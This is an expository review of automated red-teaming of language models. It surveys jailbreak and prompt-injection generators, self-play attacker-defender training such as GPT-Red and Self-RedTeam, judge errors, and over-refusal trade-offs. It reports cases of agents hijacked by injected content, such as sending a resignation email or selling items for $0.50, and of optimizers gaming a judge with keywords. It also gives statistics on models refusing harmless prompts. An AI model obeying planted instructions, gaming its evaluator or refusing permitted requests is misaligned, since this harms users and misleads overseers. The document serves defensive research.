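When Beutel and colleagues trained an attacker the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo and rewarded only success, 96% of its attacks worked, but their diversity score was 0.02, where zero means that the attacks are practically identical. The same attacker without this training scored 0.24 for diversity and succeeded 1% of the time. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes a similar dilemma for automated red-teamers more generally, which often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work.

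The usual remedy is to reward novelty as well, so that the generator maximises something like

expected success + λ × novelty

Novelty means how much an attack differs from those already found, and the developer chooses its weight, λ. If λ is zero, training does not penalize collapse. If λ is very large, the generator will produce strange prompts that the target refuses.

Novelty is also hard to measure. Programs can count shared words or compare numerical summaries of two texts, but neither method shows whether the texts exploit the same weakness. Beutel and colleagues had to penalise long attacks because the attacker could make them look original by adding arbitrary text. They also tested an earlier method that rewards novelty, and found that its attacks looked fairly uniform to humans despite seemingly high diversity scores.

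### Ways of keeping attacks varied

One way to generate varied attacks is to reuse tactics from real users. Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, collected about 16,850 prompts from two public sets of chatbot conversations in which users had obtained harmful answers. They read around 200 by hand and named 35 tactics. GPT-4 then labelled the tactics in the whole collection and found about 105,000 uses, which the researchers grouped into some 5,700 clusters. To make an attack, their system picks several tactics at random and has a language model apply them to a plain harmful request. Filters discard results that are off topic or no longer have harmful intent.

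Against GPT-4, this method, called WildTeaming, found at least one working attack for 79.9% of requests, compared with 78.6% for one of the best earlier methods. The difference was larger when the researchers asked for several distinct attacks on each request. They allowed 30 candidates per request, measured how often each method found at least one, two, three, four and five distinct working attacks, and averaged the five rates. WildTeaming scored 60.1% and the earlier method 44.9%. Another method, tested on a weaker model, had an ordinary attack success rate of 89.3% but scored only 19.4% on this measure because it could not find even a second distinct attack.

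Jiang and colleagues used the generator to build a training set of 262,000 prompts and responses, including harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks. They trained a small Llama 2 model on a sample of this set, and the success rate of attacks from the same generator fell from 71% to 1.7%. The model refused 1.6% of harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks, but 54.4% when the harmless examples were left out of its training. A developer that trains on synthetic attacks therefore also has to generate harmless prompts that look like attacks.

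Another option is to reserve a place for each kind of attack. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid with ten types of harm along one side and ten styles of attack along the other. Each of the 100 cells stores the best attack found so far for that pairing. In each round, the program picks a stored attack and a cell to improve, favouring cells whose attacks are weak. A language model rewrites the attack to suit that cell, and the judge compares the target's answer to the new attack with its answer to the cell's current one. The cell keeps the attack that produced the more harmful answer.

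An attack that works for one harm can become the starting point for another, while the grid stops one successful style from replacing the others. Near-copies can still spread between cells, so the program discards rewrites that share too much wording with the original, about 24% of rewrites. After 2,000 rounds against a small Llama 2 model, the stored attacks succeeded 92% of the time. Without the filter, they succeeded 99% of the time, but a measure of overlapping wording rose from 0.42 to 0.79.

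The grid records the weaknesses of one version of a model. Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2 on attacks from 12 of these searches, after which attacks from three other searches worked 0.3% of the time. When they ran a new search against the retrained model, its attacks worked 39% of the time. A low success rate for stored attacks is therefore weak evidence that a new search would find few that work.

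Beutel and colleagues instead built variety into the attacker's training. Their attacker makes several attempts at the same goal, learns after each one whether it worked, and gets a higher reward for attacks unlike its earlier ones. Two attacks can look different only because one is about fraud and the other about violence, so the researchers removed the part of each attack's numerical summary that reflected its goal and compared the rest, which mostly captures style.

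They also multiplied the rewards instead of adding them. Suppose a familiar attack scores 1.0 for success and 0.1 for novelty, and a fresh one scores 0.6 and 0.8. Adding the scores, with novelty weighted by λ = 0.5, gives 1.05 for the familiar attack and 1.0 for the fresh one, so the attacker keeps repeating itself. Multiplying them gives 0.1 and 0.48, which favors the fresh attack, because an attack now has to score reasonably well on every reward.

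The full method reached 79% success with a diversity score of 0.14, though results varied widely between training runs. A general moderation classifier measured this success by checking whether each answer was unsafe in any way. The attacker passed the specific test for each goal only about 3% of the time. It had mostly learned to provoke unsafe answers regardless of the goal. The same method achieved 35% success in prompt injection, where the specific test was the only measure of success.

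### Turning published papers into attacks

Since 2025, researchers have also automated keeping up with jailbreaks that others discover. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two agents. One searches an academic database for recent papers on jailbreaks, picks promising methods and writes code for them. It also proposes attacks of its own by combining ideas from several papers. If a new attack succeeds less than 30% of the time in a trial, the agent revises it before adding it to a library of attacks. The other agent chooses combinations from the library based on a record of what has worked before.

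The library began with four attacks made by people, and the first agent added eight. On Llama 3.1 70B, the system succeeded 75% of the time with only the original four, 78% with only the additions, and 82% with all of them. Some of the additions are also published methods, so it is unclear from these figures how much the agent's own ideas contributed.

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) focuses on reproducing attacks accurately. One agent extracts the method from a paper, another writes the code, and a third compares the code with the plan line by line. The system reproduced 30 attacks in an average of 28 minutes each, eight of them without any code from the original researchers. The average success rate was only 0.26 percentage points above the published figures, but individual results ranged from 16 points below to 20 points above, with a typical gap of 5.7 points. On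 five attacks, access to the original code raised the average success rate from 66.5% to 86.3%.

A large, current library of attacks matters because a model's vulnerability varies widely from one attack to another. Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks on ten models. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 resisted six of them completely, but another succeeded 94% of the time. An open-weight OpenAI model looked much safer, with an average attack success rate of 9%, but one attack succeeded 82% of the time and another 51%. A developer that tested only a few methods could easily have missed both.

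These agents have partly surpassed the methods of 2024. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, Rainbow Teaming succeeded 18% of the time on Llama 3.1 70B and never on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while AutoRedTeamer succeeded 82% and 28% of the time. The comparison probably favors AutoRedTeamer, because it used a fixed list of harmful requests and Samvelyan and colleagues had designed Rainbow Teaming for open-ended search. Other researchers have continued the older lines of work. *RainbowPlus* (2025) develops the archive further, FAR.AI extended recombination to the models of 2026 with 1,500 combinations of public techniques, and GPT-Red, which the next section covers, uses an attacker that keeps learning.

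Reading papers shortens the delay between publication and testing, but it does not help with jailbreaks that their finders keep secret. Fang and colleagues' system also handles only text attacks that need little or no access to a model's internals. When a new method does not fit the system's framework, people still have to do the engineering, so the most unusual attacks may be the slowest to enter the library.

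### When the judge is wrong

A generator that learns from a judge's verdicts will learn to exploit the judge's mistakes as well as the target's weaknesses. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) gives an example from outside jailbreaking. A program was using a judge model's scores to improve a prompt for writing explanations. Certain keywords raised the score, so the program rewrote the prompt to put a block of them in every explanation. The scores went up, although the added text was meaningless. The judge had agreed with people 80% of the time on the small set its developers used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set.

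The same thing can happen in a search for jailbreaks even if nothing in it learns. One common method sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request and keeps the answer that the judge considers most harmful. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, and its mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one false success for a request that the model always refuses is

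1 − 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A judge can therefore be almost perfect on single answers and still be useless for a search of this size.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured how often automated judges wrongly mark answers as harmful. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open-weight models and had people label 6,642 of the answers that one judge had marked as harmful. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of these harmful, or 22%. The paper prints 78%, but it also reports that answers became rarer as harmfulness increased, which fits the lower figure. Four other widely used judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

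The comparison with a coin flip applies to hard cases. One judge had already marked every answer as harmful, so the sample included few of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The human labels counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would have failed, so the number of answers that would really help an attacker was probably lower than the number labeled harmful.

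The researchers correct a claimed success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that are right. If the precision were 22%, a claimed rate of 80% would fall to about 18%. The correction leaves out successes that the judge missed, since people labelled only the positive verdicts. Because precision varies between attacks, the correction can change their ranking as well as lower their rates. Methods that take many samples benefited most from false positives, so some of the apparent progress in attack generation came from outputs that judges wrongly counted as successes.

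Automatic judges make such errors in older work too. When Samvelyan and colleagues searched for prompts that would get help with cyberattacks, the automatic judge accepted every attack in the final archives, while human experts accepted between 80% and 94%, depending on the model. Human judgment is also an imperfect standard, since two raters in the same project agreed on only 83% of general safety cases.

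False successes do the most damage when a developer trains on them. If the target actually refused, the example only teaches the model to resist something it already resists, which wastes effort. If the generator dropped the harmful goal while rewriting the prompt, the example teaches the model to refuse a harmless request. At 50% precision, half of a training set of 10,000 attacks would be mistakes like these, and the generator would keep producing them because the judge keeps rewarding them.

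Several precautions help make the judge's verdicts more reliable. Samvelyan and colleagues have the judge compare two answers instead of scoring one, partly because a generator can reach the maximum score, after which further improvements don't show. They then measure the results with other judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends requiring several positive verdicts for each harmful request. Beutel and colleagues report anecdotal evidence that narrow questions are harder to exploit than general ones, but they call the problem unsolved.

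### New wording, new combinations and new families

Researchers call attacks "novel" whether they differ from known attacks a little or a lot. The least novel are known attacks reworded. Others combine known tactics that nobody has tried together. The most novel belong to a new family, which exploits a weakness that no known attack uses. Developers would most like to find new families in advance, because patches for known attacks are least likely to cover them.

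| Method | What it has produced | Why this falls short of a new family |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues' recombination | New wording and new combinations | Users had already invented the tactics |
| Samvelyan and colleagues' archive | New wording within known styles, adapted to new harms | People choose the ten styles before the search starts |
| Beutel and colleagues' trained attacker | New wording and more varied styles | The reward measures differences between texts, not between weaknesses |
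| Zhou and colleagues' agents | New combinations, and some attacks described as novel | No test shows that these exploit a new weakness |
| Fang and colleagues' agents | Working copies of published attacks | The system is meant to reproduce known methods |

WildTeaming found tactics that researchers had not documented, but it found them in logs, and people had thought of them first. Zhou and colleagues' agent has the best claim to inventing new attacks. To prove it, they would have to show that an attack still works on a model trained against every known family of attacks, and that it stops working when they remove the feature it supposedly exploits. A high success rate on an ordinary model is not enough to show that an attack is new.

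New combinations are still worth finding because a model that resists each tactic on its own may fail when two appear together, as in the earlier example of 20 techniques. WildTeaming's clusters alone allow about 16 million pairs, far more than people could test by hand. Even a machine can try only a sample, and how the developer chooses that sample again depends on what they count as novel.

### The danger of building attack generators

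Criminals can use the same programs that developers use to find jailbreaks. Fang and colleagues admit that their system may make misuse easier by reducing the work of reproducing published attacks, but they have made the code public. Zhou and colleagues worry about an escalation in which attacks improve faster than defences. The attacker model is also a hazard. Beutel and colleagues started from a model without safety training because a safety-trained one might have refused to write attacks.

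Samvelyan and colleagues argued in 2024 that their method would not appeal to malicious users, since it needs a lot of computing power and is bad at producing a prompt for one particular purpose. Later systems have weakened this argument. AutoRedTeamer works on specific requests. After 82 calls to language models to build its attack library, it needed about 14 calls per request against Llama 3.1 70B.

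Unlike outsiders who use the same tools, developers can attack their own models as often as they like and before anyone else has access. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out proprietary models partly because sending harmful requests often got accounts suspended. Attackers can avoid this by practising on open-weight models first. Of the attacks that Rainbow Teaming found against a small Llama 3 model, 66% also worked on GPT-4o when the researchers allowed four answers to each prompt. But attacks do not always transfer between models, and one of Fang and colleagues' attacks always succeeded on one model and never on another.

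A company that hosts its own model seems to have a strong case for building attack generators, because it can fix what it finds and attackers will have similar tools anyway. The case for publishing everything the generators produce is much weaker. A general description of a search method gives attackers little they couldn't already get, but they can immediately use a list of attacks that still work on a current model.

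OpenAI similarly warns that red-teaming in general could speed up misuse if it exposes a little-known jailbreak. It calls for information controls, strict access limits and responsible disclosure, but gives few details of how it applies them to automated attackers. A reasonable minimum would be to keep the attacker model and the unpatched jailbreaks it finds as secure as the target model's weights, and to give staff access only to the results they need.

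Generators that read papers are also vulnerable to prompt injection, because someone could plant instructions in a paper or its code to take control of the agents that process it. Fang and colleagues recommend that future versions treat every paper and repository as untrusted and inspect code in an isolated environment.

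## Training a model against an attacker that keeps learning

The simplest way to use generated attacks to protect a model is to add them to its training data, paired with the responses it should have given. This can make the model look safer than it is, because a new search may still find attacks that work, as with Samvelyan and colleagues' retrained Llama 2.

In self-play, an attacker model and a defender model train against each other, so whenever the defender improves, the attacker has to find different attacks. OpenAI used the method on a very large scale in 2026, and academic groups have tried several versions on small open-weight models.

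### The training problem

Self-play tries to solve

min over *D* of max over *A* of [*H*(*A*, *D*) + λ × *F*(*D*)]

where *D* is a defender and *A* is an attacker. *H* is the share of the attacker's attempts that get a harmful result, *F* is the share of harmless requests that the defender refuses, and λ is the weight the developer gives to those refusals. For each possible defender, the inner part looks for the attacker that does the most damage. The outer part then picks the defender whose worst case is least bad.

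Without the penalty, the best defender would be one that refuses everything. With the penalty, that model scores λ, because its *H* is 0 and its *F* is 1, and lower scores are better. A useful model that complies with 5% of the worst attacker's attempts and refuses 2% of harmless requests scores 0.05 + 0.02λ. The useful model scores better when λ is 1, with 0.07 against 1, but if λ is below about 0.051, refusing everything scores better and training will push the defender towards it.

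*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) derives a safety guarantee from a similar formula. A reward model scores each exchange between −1 and 1, and a plain refusal is assumed to score 0. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it. Since the defender can always refuse, it can keep its score at 0 or above against any attacker. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy, the defender must therefore score at least 0 on every prompt, so the reward model would count every response as safe.

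The guarantee depends on reaching an exact equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues concede training is unlikely to do. The reward model can also be wrong, and a defender that refuses everything would satisfy the theorem. No one can calculate the inner maximum for a real language model, so developers train one or a few attackers and hope to come close. If the best attack they find works 5% of the time, the best possible attack may work far more often.

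### One round of training

Liu and colleagues call their system Self-RedTeam. It uses a single model that takes both roles, and a round goes as follows:

1. Attack. The attacker receives a plain request and rewrites it. Half of the requests are harmful, and it tries to disguise these. The other half are harmless, and it tries to make them look suspicious.
2. Judge. The defender replies, and a judge model decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether it was a refusal.
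3. Train the defender. If each verdict is worth one point, the defender gains two points for refusing a harmful prompt or for safely answering a harmless one. It gets nothing for refusing a harmless prompt, and loses two points for giving harmful help.
4. Retrain the attacker. It receives the opposite score, so it profits both from harmful answers and from needless refusals. It also earns a reward for keeping the intent of the original request, which discourages it from winning with a different question.

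The next round starts with a somewhat better attacker and a somewhat better defender. Some groups update the two sides in turns instead. In the Microsoft study *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) switch which side they train every ten training steps. They also train the attacker alone first, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. If both sides start untrained, the defender soon wins nearly every exchange and has little left to learn from.

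### Stale attacks, needless refusals and circles

Liu and colleagues found that a defender trained on a fixed set of attacks quickly became almost perfect on those attacks but did worse on attacks from other sources. They tested the open-weight model Qwen2.5-14B on WildJailbreak, a collection that Jiang and colleagues built with their attack generator. The attacks worked 74.2% of the time on the original model, 50.5% after training on fixed attacks and 37.2% after self-play.

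An attacker also stops learning if its target never changes. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) report in *Active Attacks* that the attacker often settles on a few easy tactics, even when it gets extra reward for variety. Retraining the target on the attacks found so far removes the reward for repeating them. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, an attacker facing a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, whereas under self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

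Any method that mainly rewards safety can lead a model to refuse harmless requests. Liu and colleagues compared self-play with an earlier hardening method on Llama 3.1 8B, using harmless questions that sound dangerous. The original model answered 92.4% of them. It answered 0.4% after the earlier method and about 95% after self-play. Rewarding good answers to harmless prompts did not always prevent needless refusals. Versions of the model that did not reason privately before replying answered only 52.8% of another set of harmless prompts, compared with 93.6% for the full method.

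The two sides can also repeat the same cycle of attacks and defenses. Suppose a small defender can learn to resist either role-play or ciphers, but not both. Attacks succeed 10% of the time if they are the kind it has learned to resist, and 60% of the time otherwise. The attacker uses role-play, so the defender learns to resist it, and the success rate drops to 10%. The attacker then switches to ciphers, and the rate returns to 60%. When the defender learns to resist ciphers, it forgets how to resist role-play, so the attacker goes back to role-play. A developer who measured the success rate only after the defender's turns would see 10% every time and might wrongly conclude that the model was secure.

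The usual remedy is to keep old attacks or old opponents in training. Yun and colleagues pool the attacks from every round and train the final model on all of them. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) restart each defender from the original model and train it on stored successful attacks, so that it does not lose defenses learned earlier. A developer can also test each new attacker against all the old defenders, and each new defender against all the old attackers. This would reveal whether they are cycling through the same attacks and defenses, which testing only the latest pair can miss.

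### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the largest documented safety training run for language models. GPT-Red is an attacker model that OpenAI keeps for internal use. It started as a copy of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI trained it mostly on prompt injection.

OpenAI built the training exercises from ordinary tasks in its regular training, such as searching the web, reading email or editing code. Each exercise interrupts the defender partway through a task and lets GPT-Red alter something that an outsider could plausibly control, such as one search result, the body of an email or a local file. GPT-Red's goal might be to make the defender send private data to an outside address. It can try draft attacks on the defender and revise them based on the results before it submits a final version. It can also write programs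 that test many variants at once.

GPT-Red earns a reward if its final attack achieves the goal within the rules. Automatic checks reject attacks that change anything a real outsider couldn't reach, and rejected attacks earn nothing. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and completing the user's original task. The second condition, like the penalty for needless refusals, discourages excessive caution, because a defender that stops work whenever a web page looks odd fails the task.

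These rewards do not have to sum to zero. If the defender ignores the attack but fails at the task, both sides lose. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues that attackers and defenders in safety training generally have different but not exactly opposite goals, and that their rewards should reflect this. The single formula above therefore simplifies what OpenAI did.

In early experiments with one defender, the attacker often ended up using only a few tactics. OpenAI therefore used a varied pool of defenders, including its most robust earlier models. Because these models resist different kinds of attack, GPT-Red has to probe each one for its particular weaknesses. In a trial with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others. In a smaller self-play experiment, later versions of the attacker were better than earlier ones at breaking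 nearly every version of the defender, which is some evidence against circling.

The run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues give no absolute figure, but few organisations other than the largest developers could afford to repeat it.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red to write prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. By then GPT-Red had finished its own training, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a post published with the paper. So GPT-5.6 trained on attacks from a very strong attacker that was no longer learning, while the defenders in the self-play run had faced one that still was. OpenAI had trained several earlier models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the post.

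### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as the company's best production model of four months earlier on its hardest benchmark for direct prompt injection. A direct injection is an attempt in the user's own message to override the developer's instructions, whereas an indirect one comes in outside material such as a web page. The post does not give the two failure rates, so the drop could have been from 30% to 5% or from 3% to 0.5%, which would leave attackers with very different chances of success.

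According to the post, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, or one in 2,000. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made a thousand of them would still have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

GPT-5.6 did worse on harder tests. Wallace and colleagues kept some kinds of task out of its training, including all software tasks in which the model uses tools with wide access. They also ranked a set of attacks by how often each worked, trained the model on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in these tests. Wrong labels and ambiguous cases keep any model from reaching 100%, so the true failure rates are probably somewhat lower. Still, the training clearly protected the model much better against attacks like those it had seen than against the strongest unfamiliar ones.

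An early version of GPT-Red also discovered what may well be a new family of attacks, which exploit a model's difficulty in telling its own reasoning from text it has read. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had already trained to rank instructions by source, resisted only 5.2% of a test set of these attacks, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. Wallace and colleagues say the attack was new when they found it, although another group discovered it independently at about the same time.

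The comparison with human testers used scenarios from a public 2025 prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, and the human testers found one in 13%. Self-play explains only part of the gap. GPT-5.5, which was not trained as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack without testing it on the target, and did much better when it could test drafts. GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find whole classes of attack that GPT-Red does not consider.

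OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on a real system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. This is only one case, but it shows that GPT-Red's attacks can work outside the exercises it trained on.

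OpenAI made all of these measurements on its own models, and GPT-Red generated many of the test attacks. The claim about usefulness is the hardest to assess. OpenAI says the extra robustness left normal capabilities unaffected and did not come from refusing legitimate requests, but the post includes no figures for either.

The results also provide little evidence about requests for dangerous help. GPT-Red trained on jailbreaks, with a judge scoring how close the defender's answer came to the most harmful one possible. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that it trained less on jailbreaks, attacks spread over several turns and attacks that use images. Their published results for GPT-5.6 all concern prompt injection, and other researchers have found a universal jailbreak for the model.

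This kind of training suits prompt injection better than jailbreaks. A program can often check whether a secret leaked or a command ran, and the defender can follow the fairly simple rule of ignoring orders from sources with no authority to give them. No such rule separates a dangerous chemistry question from a student's homework. For jailbreaks, the judge has to rate how harmful an answer is, and both the attacker and the defender can learn to exploit its mistakes.

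### The Atlas loop and Gemini

Seven months before it announced GPT-Red, OpenAI had used a trained attacker to protect ChatGPT Atlas, a product already on the market. Atlas is a web browser in which an AI agent can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that sends a proposed injection to a simulator. The simulator returns a full record of how the agent would reason and act if it read the injection. The attacker then revises the injection and tries again, several times if necessary.

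In one example, the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While doing so, the agent opens a malicious email and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI reports that its attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports.

When the attacker finds a new class of injection, OpenAI trains the agent against it, giving priority to attacks that currently succeed. By 22 December 2025, it had released a retrained agent to all Atlas users. It also used records of the attacks to improve monitoring and the agent's safety instructions. OpenAI gives no attack success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much safer the agent became. The company says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'"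 and compares it to online scams.

Google DeepMind described its work on Gemini in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (May 2025). Wallace and colleagues group this work with earlier projects that either instructed an existing model to attack or trained an attacker on narrow goals in a few settings. They present GPT-Red as a large advance in scale over all of them, though the Gemini work is a competitor's.

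### Academic versions and their results

University and industry researchers have published far more detail about smaller systems, including how much the training reduced the models' usefulness. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o extract attack strategies from ten papers on jailbreaks. An attacker built on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model then used and revised these strategies against a defender that other researchers had already hardened. The attacker made eight attempts at each of 100 harmful goals outside the training set, and the researchers counted a goal as achieved if any attempt worked.

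| Stage | Harmful goals achieved |
|---|---|
| Original attacker against the original defender | 55% |
| After training the attacker | 73% |
| After training the defender | 4% |
| After training the attacker again | 9% |
| After training the defender again | 7% |

The attacker gained only five percentage points in the second round. It kept improving against a separate hardened model, where its success rose from 39% to 60% over the two rounds, so the defender may have become difficult to attack, at least for this attacker. But the experiment ended after two rounds, and the last change, from 9% to 7%, amounts to two goals out of 100.

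The success rate of another attack, which disguises requests as programming tasks and was included in the defender's training, fell from 68.5% to zero. The protection was weaker against an attack missing from the training, which succeeded every time on the original defender, 96% of the time after one round and 38% after two. The average score on 11 tests of usefulness barely changed, from 56.2% to 56.3%, but a large gain on one of the programming tests helped offset losses on others. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 75.4% to 68.5%, and performance at following precise instructions fell from 60.1% to 54.1%.

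Yun and colleagues used much smaller attackers and four defenders with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They periodically trained the defender to refuse the attacks found so far, then reset the attacker to its starting state so that it would start its search again. Prompts from the six methods they compared succeeded about 60% of the time on the original models and 0.3% of the time after this training, compared with 9% after training with the best earlier method. They also trained one defender with the new method and one with the older method, then tested each on the other method's attacks. About 31% of the new method's attacks got past the older method's defender, while only 0.07% of the older method's attacks got past the new method's defender.

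Updating the defender added only 78 minutes to a run of about 22 and a half hours. Nine other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, resisted more than 97% of the test attacks after training on the prompts collected from attacks on a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

These figures are weaker evidence about jailbreaks than they appear, because many of the prompts are plain questions that happen to produce answers the classifier flags. One example in the paper is whether it is wrong to dislike someone of another race, which most people would want a model to answer. Yun and colleagues train the defender to refuse such prompts. They report that one trained model kept its scores on six general tests, but these tests do not measure whether it now refuses harmless questions on sensitive topics.

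Liu and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks fell from 67.5% to 21.4%. The model answered 93.6% of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, down from 98.4%. Attacks that adapt to the model's replies were harder to stop. On Qwen2.5-14B, self-play cut the success rate from 21.8% to 10.8% for a method that keeps rewording a single message, but only from 76% to 66% for one that plans whole conversations. The training game consisted of single exchanges, which may explain the smaller improvement against whole conversations.

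Results for the same model show that safety and usefulness can conflict. When Liu and colleagues trained it on the game alone, its win rate against GPT-4o on a test of open-ended requests fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Mixing in ordinary helpful examples raised the win rate to 38.1%, but WildJailbreak attacks then succeeded 37.2% of the time instead of 27.2%. Self-play also took 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed attacks.

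These studies are hard to compare because they use different models and tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues provide a comparison on a single defender, Qwen2.5-7B. Their comparison includes AdvGame, the system from *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, which trains a separate attacker and defender at the same time. The persona jailbreaks in the table come from the collection Shen and colleagues made in 2023.

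| Training | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | Persona jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless prompts resembling jailbreaks that the model answers | Harmless questions that sound dangerous that the model answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9% | 39.3% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam, from Liu and colleagues | 41.1% | 36.6% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 8.5% | 10.3% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, 7-billion-parameter attacker | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
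| Bullwinkel and colleagues, 14-billion-parameter attacker | 21.2% | 24.0% | 88.8% | 93.6% |

AdvGame stopped the most attacks, but it refused nearly one in five harmless questions that sounded dangerous, while the untrained model refused fewer than one in twenty. Bullwinkel and colleagues' method avoided most of these refusals but let more attacks through. With the larger attacker, their defender was safer on both sets of attacks but refused more of the harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks.

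The figures for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame come from the AdvGame paper and differ from Liu and colleagues' results for the same base model. Liu and colleagues report that persona jailbreaks succeeded 22.2% of the time after self-play, and that the model answered 96.0% of the questions that sounded dangerous. The discrepancy may come from differences in set-up, but it makes small gaps in the table weak grounds for choosing between the methods.

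Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that their attacker narrowed to a small set of framings during training. They suspect this is why the defender still struggled with persona jailbreaks. Two recent techniques for keeping a model's output varied did not solve the problem, because they mostly changed the wording and left the main strategy in place. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding new strategies directly or training against a varied pool of defenders, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red.

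### Ending the cycle or moving it inside the company

With Atlas, OpenAI follows much the same stages as the reactive patching cycle. The main difference is that OpenAI's own model finds the attack, so the repair can begin before anyone suffers a real one. OpenAI can also see its agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't. Because OpenAI retrains the agent itself, the repair can protect against more attacks than a new filter for one kind of text.

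Finding attacks in-house does not end the cycle, because attackers keep learning after a model is released, while the model stays the same until its next update. GPT-5.6 faced attacks from a version of GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5, so its results don't measure how well it would resist an attacker trained specifically to beat it. Wallace and colleagues expect more robust models to help them train stronger attackers, whose attacks would in turn improve the next models. OpenAI also says it kept finding new threats that could break existing models as it scaled up self-play. If more search still finds new attacks, the earlier searches fell short of the worst case in the formula.

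The internal search also covers only the goals, tasks and kinds of access that the developer builds into it. A user who thinks of something else can still find an attack that has to be patched after release, which is one reason OpenAI continues to use human testers, other layers of safeguards and live monitoring. Attacks found this way can improve the internal search. OpenAI says it can feed techniques seen in real attacks on Atlas into the search, imitate the attackers and use the results to strengthen its defences.

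## Whether training on known attacks protects against later ones

A developer can train only on attacks that a person or a program has already found, even when the program is as strong as GPT-Red. The training is much more useful if it also stops attacks that appear after release. Many published results don't measure whether it does, because the researchers tested a safeguard on attacks from the same collection as its training data.

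### Splitting attacks by date

A fair test puts the researcher in the developer's position, with only the attacks known before a chosen date to train on. The researcher then tests the detector on attack families published after that date. The detector's threshold also has to stay fixed, since a detector can catch more attacks by blocking more of everything.

The more common method is to shuffle one collection of attacks and set aside a random part for testing. This could be misleading with a dataset like the one Piet and colleagues built, which includes 3,000 jailbreak prompts made from only 76 exploits, or about 39 prompts per exploit, each with a different harmful request. If a researcher trained on a random 80% of these prompts, nearly every exploit in the test set would also be in the training set. Even if an exploit had only five copies, a copy in the test set would have just a 0.2⁴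 = 0.16% chance of having no other copy in the training set. A detector could therefore score almost perfectly by memorising the text of the 76 exploits.

Piet and colleagues split their data by date instead, and found that an unchanged detector missed more jailbreaks as the months passed. Their test is still easier than a split by date suggests, because they drew each day's sample from all the jailbreaks then listed on one website, in proportion to their popularity, so later months could still contain exploits from the training month. Their detector also started from Llama 3.2, which Meta released in 2024, so its original training data may have described the jailbreaks of late 2023. Even with weekly retraining, the detector missed most attacks of the two machine-generated kinds that were absent from the dataset.

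Another method leaves one whole dataset out of training at a time and tests the classifier on it. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares this with random splits on 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. The researchers merged two that used the same set-up. Of the resulting 17, six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could often get the right answer by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, cites work in which random splits inflated a standard measure of accuracy by several points compared with leaving out a dataset, and many of the features the classifiers relied on were shortcuts of this kind.

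Leaving a dataset out of training removes these shortcuts but doesn't test protection against later attacks, because two datasets from the same year may contain the same attack families.

### Old skills in new combinations

Training on old attacks would protect well against later ones if the later ones were rarely very new. Dabas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* for the hypothesis that new jailbreaks mostly recombine skills from earlier attacks. A skill is a single trick for weakening a refusal, such as setting a request in a story.

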